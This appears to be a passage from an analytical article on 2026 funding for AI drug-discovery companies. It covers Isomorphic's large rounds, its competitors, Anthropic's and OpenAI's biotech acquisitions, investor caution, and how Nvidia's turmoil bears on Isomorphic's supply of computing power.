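The share of the year's biotech funding that went to AI companies depends on how they are defined. In September, Eluri's outlet, Capsul News, found that "AI-enabled" companies accounted for five of the year's ten largest biopharma rounds. Isomorphic, NewLimit and Parabilis, all in BioSpace's top five, use AI to design drugs and raised 80 per cent of the top five's total. Excluding Isomorphic, the share is 51 per cent. Jory Bell, a partner at the investment firm Playground Global, said in GEN's *Pharma Races to Scale AI as Billions Flow into Drug Discovery* that any new biotech company would now use AI as a core part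 of its work. If he is right, the category will soon be of little use for distinguishing between biotech companies.

Britain also had fewer, larger rounds. Two days after Isomorphic's announcement, The Biotech Times' *UK life sciences raises $4.9bn in 2026 as round count falls* (2026) reported figures from the data company Tracxn. British life-science companies had raised $4.9 billion in 124 rounds, close to the 2025 amount but from far fewer deals. Because this total is smaller than Isomorphic's $5 billion Series C, it must exclude that round, which would roughly double it.

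In China, AI drug companies raised nearly 15.8 billion yuan (just over $2 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to 虎嗅网. That was less than half of what Isomorphic raised in November, but more than three times the Chinese total for 2025 and more than the previous three years combined. The money went to 44 companies in 57 deals, and large deals accounted for almost 60 per cent of it.

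### Competitors' funding

Isomorphic's competitors have raised far less. The amounts below come from Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, except NewLimit's, which comes from BioSpace.

| Company | What it does | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewLimit | Designs treatments for ageing cells | June 2026 | $435 million |
| Enveda | Uses its own discovery platform; has drugs in early trials | September 2026 | $311 million |
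| Insilico Medicine | Developed rentosertib, now in Phase 3 | December 2025 | $293 million (IPO) |
| Pathos AI | Uses AI agents to guide cancer drug development and choose patients | October 2026 | $237 million |
| Boltz | Develops the open Boltz models | November 2026 | $110 million |
| PsiThera | Designs immunology pills with physics-based software | November 2026 | $25 million |

Together, these six companies raised about $1.4 billion, two thirds of what Isomorphic raised in May. Another competitor, Xaira Therapeutics, launched in 2024 with more than $1 billion and has spent its first years building models of living cells, according to GEN.

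Boltz announced its round the day after Isomorphic's and says it works with six of the world's 20 largest drug companies. Isomorphic had announced deals with four by the end of that week. Boltz did not say how much those six companies pay, and using a model commits a drug company to much less than a joint research programme does. Still, its customer list suggests that large drug companies see some value in models they can run themselves.

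Andreessen Horowitz had already backed Boltz before joining Isomorphic's round, so it stands to gain whether drug companies come to prefer open models or Isomorphic's secret one.

Other competitors have been selling access to their models. In the spring, Chai Discovery, which designs antibodies, agreed to give Pfizer early use of its Chai-3 model and a custom version trained on Pfizer's data. Lilly, one of Isomorphic's first partners, had signed with Chai in January. Genesis Molecular AI expanded a deal with the drug company Incyte that could be worth more than $1 billion, though most of such a total usually depends on later success, as with Isomorphic's deals.

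### OpenAI and Anthropic enter drug research

Two much larger AI companies also moved into the field in 2026. In April, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, bought Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. Coefficient had about ten employees, so Anthropic paid roughly $40 million per employee. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who runs biology and life sciences at Anthropic, said in May that his team had so far concentrated on teaching Claude the underlying science and wanted Coefficient's help with planning and managing a drug programme from start to finish (GEN).

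In October Anthropic disclosed that it had bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy. Dogum reported that Mithril's programmes became Anthropic's first in-house drug projects. Anthropic could therefore compete with Isomorphic in developing drugs as well as in selling software, although on a tiny scale so far. A week before that disclosure, OpenAI had announced its purchase of Orchestra Bio, which it wants to use to build agents that connect scientific findings with drug development decisions.

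Simon Barnett, a partner at the investment firm Dimension, told GEN that drug-design companies had to consider "whether frontier AI labs may eventually subsume their technology". Dimension had owned part of the start-up Coefficient and made money when Anthropic, a frontier AI lab, bought it.

Isomorphic is better protected than most start-ups. A general model that reads papers and plans experiments still needs a way to predict how a molecule will bind, and IsoDDE was ahead of the public alternatives on small molecules when Isomorphic published its results. But a general model can use open tools such as Boltz-2 for those predictions. The closer the open tools come to IsoDDE, the less Isomorphic's lead helps it against a competitor with a stronger planning model and more money.

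The companies are also competing for the same researchers. Google DeepMind broke up its original AlphaFold team in July, and some members went to Isomorphic, according to 虎嗅网. Jumper went to Anthropic.

### Investors who want more evidence

Investors had grown more selective about AI companies well before November, when Eluri reported that the AI label alone no longer attracted money. In May, Zercher told BioSpace that over two years investors had pushed AI drug companies "away from platform promises and toward clinical specificity". Robert Stanislaro of FTI Consulting said biotech investors in general were "recalibrating their measures of confidence, not expanding their tolerance for risk".

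Sharad Chandra Vinayak, of the research firm DelveInsight, told BioSpace the opposite, that investors in early 2026 had preferred platforms to companies with a single drug. His best example was Isomorphic. The answer depends partly on whether one counts dollars or deals, because a single $2.1 billion round makes platforms look popular in dollars even if most investors chose companies with a drug in trials.

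The two groups also have few investors in common. Zercher told MedCity News that none of the backers in Isomorphic's May round was a traditional biotech investor. He said biotech funds invest in AI companies but set "a higher evidence barrier", which he thought was good. He was comfortable with technology investors taking the larger risks, because biotech funds would then not lose money if a single preclinical company failed.

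If Isomorphic's first drugs did badly, investors might well lower their valuations of every company that makes similar claims, including those with better evidence.

Investors who specialise in AI and biology set fairly demanding tests. Rohan Ganesh of Obvious Ventures, which has backed Boltz, told GEN that an accurate model is "meaningless" unless it changes the pace or the odds of success in trials. Nobody can yet judge Isomorphic by that standard, because all its published evidence is about accuracy. Bell thought the advantage came from data rather than models. He has an interest in saying so, since his firm backs a company that collects data on how drugs spread through living animals, but the doubts about IsoDDE's training data lend his view some support.

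GEN reported two explanations for the May round from Andrii Buvailo, an analyst of AI in biotech. Alphabet and Thrive might be confident enough in the platform to want to buy shares before trial data changed the price. Or valuations might have "fully decoupled from clinical proof", with investors paying for computational promise alone.

Buying before the data arrives makes sense only for investors who already expect the data to be good. The outside investors' reasons for expecting that are either unpublished laboratory results or the promise of the computational methods. The higher price in November is consistent with both explanations, so they are hard to separate.

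### Nvidia and the fall in AI shares

Nvidia makes most of the processors used to train and run large AI models. In the second quarter of its 2027 financial year, which ended in the summer of 2026, it took in $96.2 billion, including $89 billion from data centres. On 12 November Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, resigned. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's abrupt departure shakes AI industry's foundations* (Hof, 2026).

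The stock market's first reaction to Jensen Huang's resignation was fairly narrow. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigns* (Franzen, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that shares in Nvidia and some companies that depend on it fell that day, while shares in rival chip makers AMD and Broadcom rose. Investors seemed to expect customers to keep buying AI chips, perhaps from other suppliers.

Their larger worry was about money. Nvidia had been financing some of its own customers, in what critics call circular financing:

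1. Nvidia invests in an AI company or guarantees some of its costs.
2. The AI company uses the money to rent computing from a data-centre operator.
3. The operator buys Nvidia's chips, often with borrowed money.

This lets the industry build faster than its sales would allow, but one failure can hurt every company in the chain. In October the International Monetary Fund reviewed 14 such transactions made since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, tied to $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. Huang had negotiated many of Nvidia's relationships, and investors did not know whether a successor would be as generous.

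Within days the selling had spread to technology shares more widely. On 17 November, Kristin Jensen attributed this to Huang's fall and the early November election results, in which voters showed their anger at data centres. Isomorphic announced its round that morning.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq two days later, in what Dogum called the largest IPO on record. It had aimed to raise more than $64 billion, almost 13 times the Series C. Investors were therefore still willing to buy AI shares, even in a bad week.

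Nvidia's shares later rallied on reports that Huang might be reinstated. The Information's *AI Stocks' Big Worry* reported that the rally reversed in late November, with the shares falling nearly 6 per cent in a day. By then investors were worried about a glut of chips instead. If chip makers produce more than data centres can profitably use, prices fall, and lenders who accepted chips as collateral may not recover all their money.

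On 4 December Nvidia fell almost another 8 per cent after Semafor reported that it would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. This time AMD and Broadcom fell about as much, so investors no longer expected Nvidia's rivals to gain from its trouble. Investors had also learned that OpenAI was behind its sales target. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, lost 12 per cent. Anthropic rose 4 per cent, according to Deutscher.

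### Isomorphic's computing supply

These events could affect a drug-design company directly. If Nvidia's new management delivered its next chips late, or if a data-centre operator ran out of money, a customer could run short of computing power in the middle of a project.

Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic has "very secure compute pipelines", which Dina contrasted with other AI companies' worries about Nvidia. He did not explain in the reported remarks why the supply is secure, but the obvious reason is Google. Google, Alphabet's main business, designs its own AI processors, called tensor processing units (TPUs), with help from Broadcom, and runs many of the world's largest data centres.

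Isomorphic has not published its terms for using Google's chips or confirmed how much of its work runs on them. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on Google's TPUs, and the version of AlphaFold 3 that outside academics can download requires an Nvidia processor. With that history, Isomorphic could probably move its models from one kind of chip to the other, though this would take time.

Isomorphic may not get all the computing capacity it wants, even with Alphabet as its parent. Google needs its processors for Gemini models and for cloud customers, who pay a market price. A drug company that won't have a product for years could easily get lower priority. Hassabis's new post as Alphabet's chief scientist presumably helps Isomorphic, although he would have to choose between it and projects that earn Google money today.

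Isomorphic also needs much less computing power than companies that build general AI models. At the rental price assumed earlier, 100 training runs as large as OpenDDE's would cost about $83 million, less than 2 per cent of the Series C. Isomorphic probably trains larger models and spends heavily on searching for molecules, but even spending the entire $5 billion on Nvidia's chips would add up to less than five days of Nvidia's sales.

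A glut of chips would lower Isomorphic's costs, because it buys or rents computing and does not sell it. Nvidia was not among the investors that Isomorphic named, and as far as the company has disclosed, its funding does not depend on the circular deals that worried the IMF. The greater danger is that falling AI shares could leave its backers, several of which own stakes in other AI companies, with less to invest when it next raises money.

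### Raising money during the sell-off

Jensen wrote that Isomorphic's investors "appear unfazed" by the trouble in the AI industry, but this is hard to judge because many of them may have decided to invest while AI shares were still rising. Bloomberg had reported the talks in early October, more than a month before Huang resigned, and the size of the round and its likely price eight days before the resignation.

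The deal had reportedly not closed by 4 November, so some investors may have signed after the resignation. If so, one can conclude only that too few of them withdrew to stop the round. A firm that withdrew from an agreed deal because of one bad week would also have damaged its reputation with other founders. The final price is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the investors used the turmoil to negotiate a discount.

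Anthropic's IPO is better evidence of investors' mood after 12 November, because investors in a public offering can usually change or cancel their orders until shortly before trading starts. But Anthropic has large and growing sales, so its success is weak evidence of what the same investors would pay for a company whose products are years away.

OpenAI's experience is less reassuring. The Financial Times reported that by the start of December the company had cut the target for its private round from $30 billion to $20 billion and lowered its asking valuation to $1.25 trillion. Slower sales may explain much of that. Even so, November would have been a better month than December to close a deal for several billion dollars from technology investors. Isomorphic had its money by then and, at the spending rate assumed earlier, will not need to raise more for at least five years.
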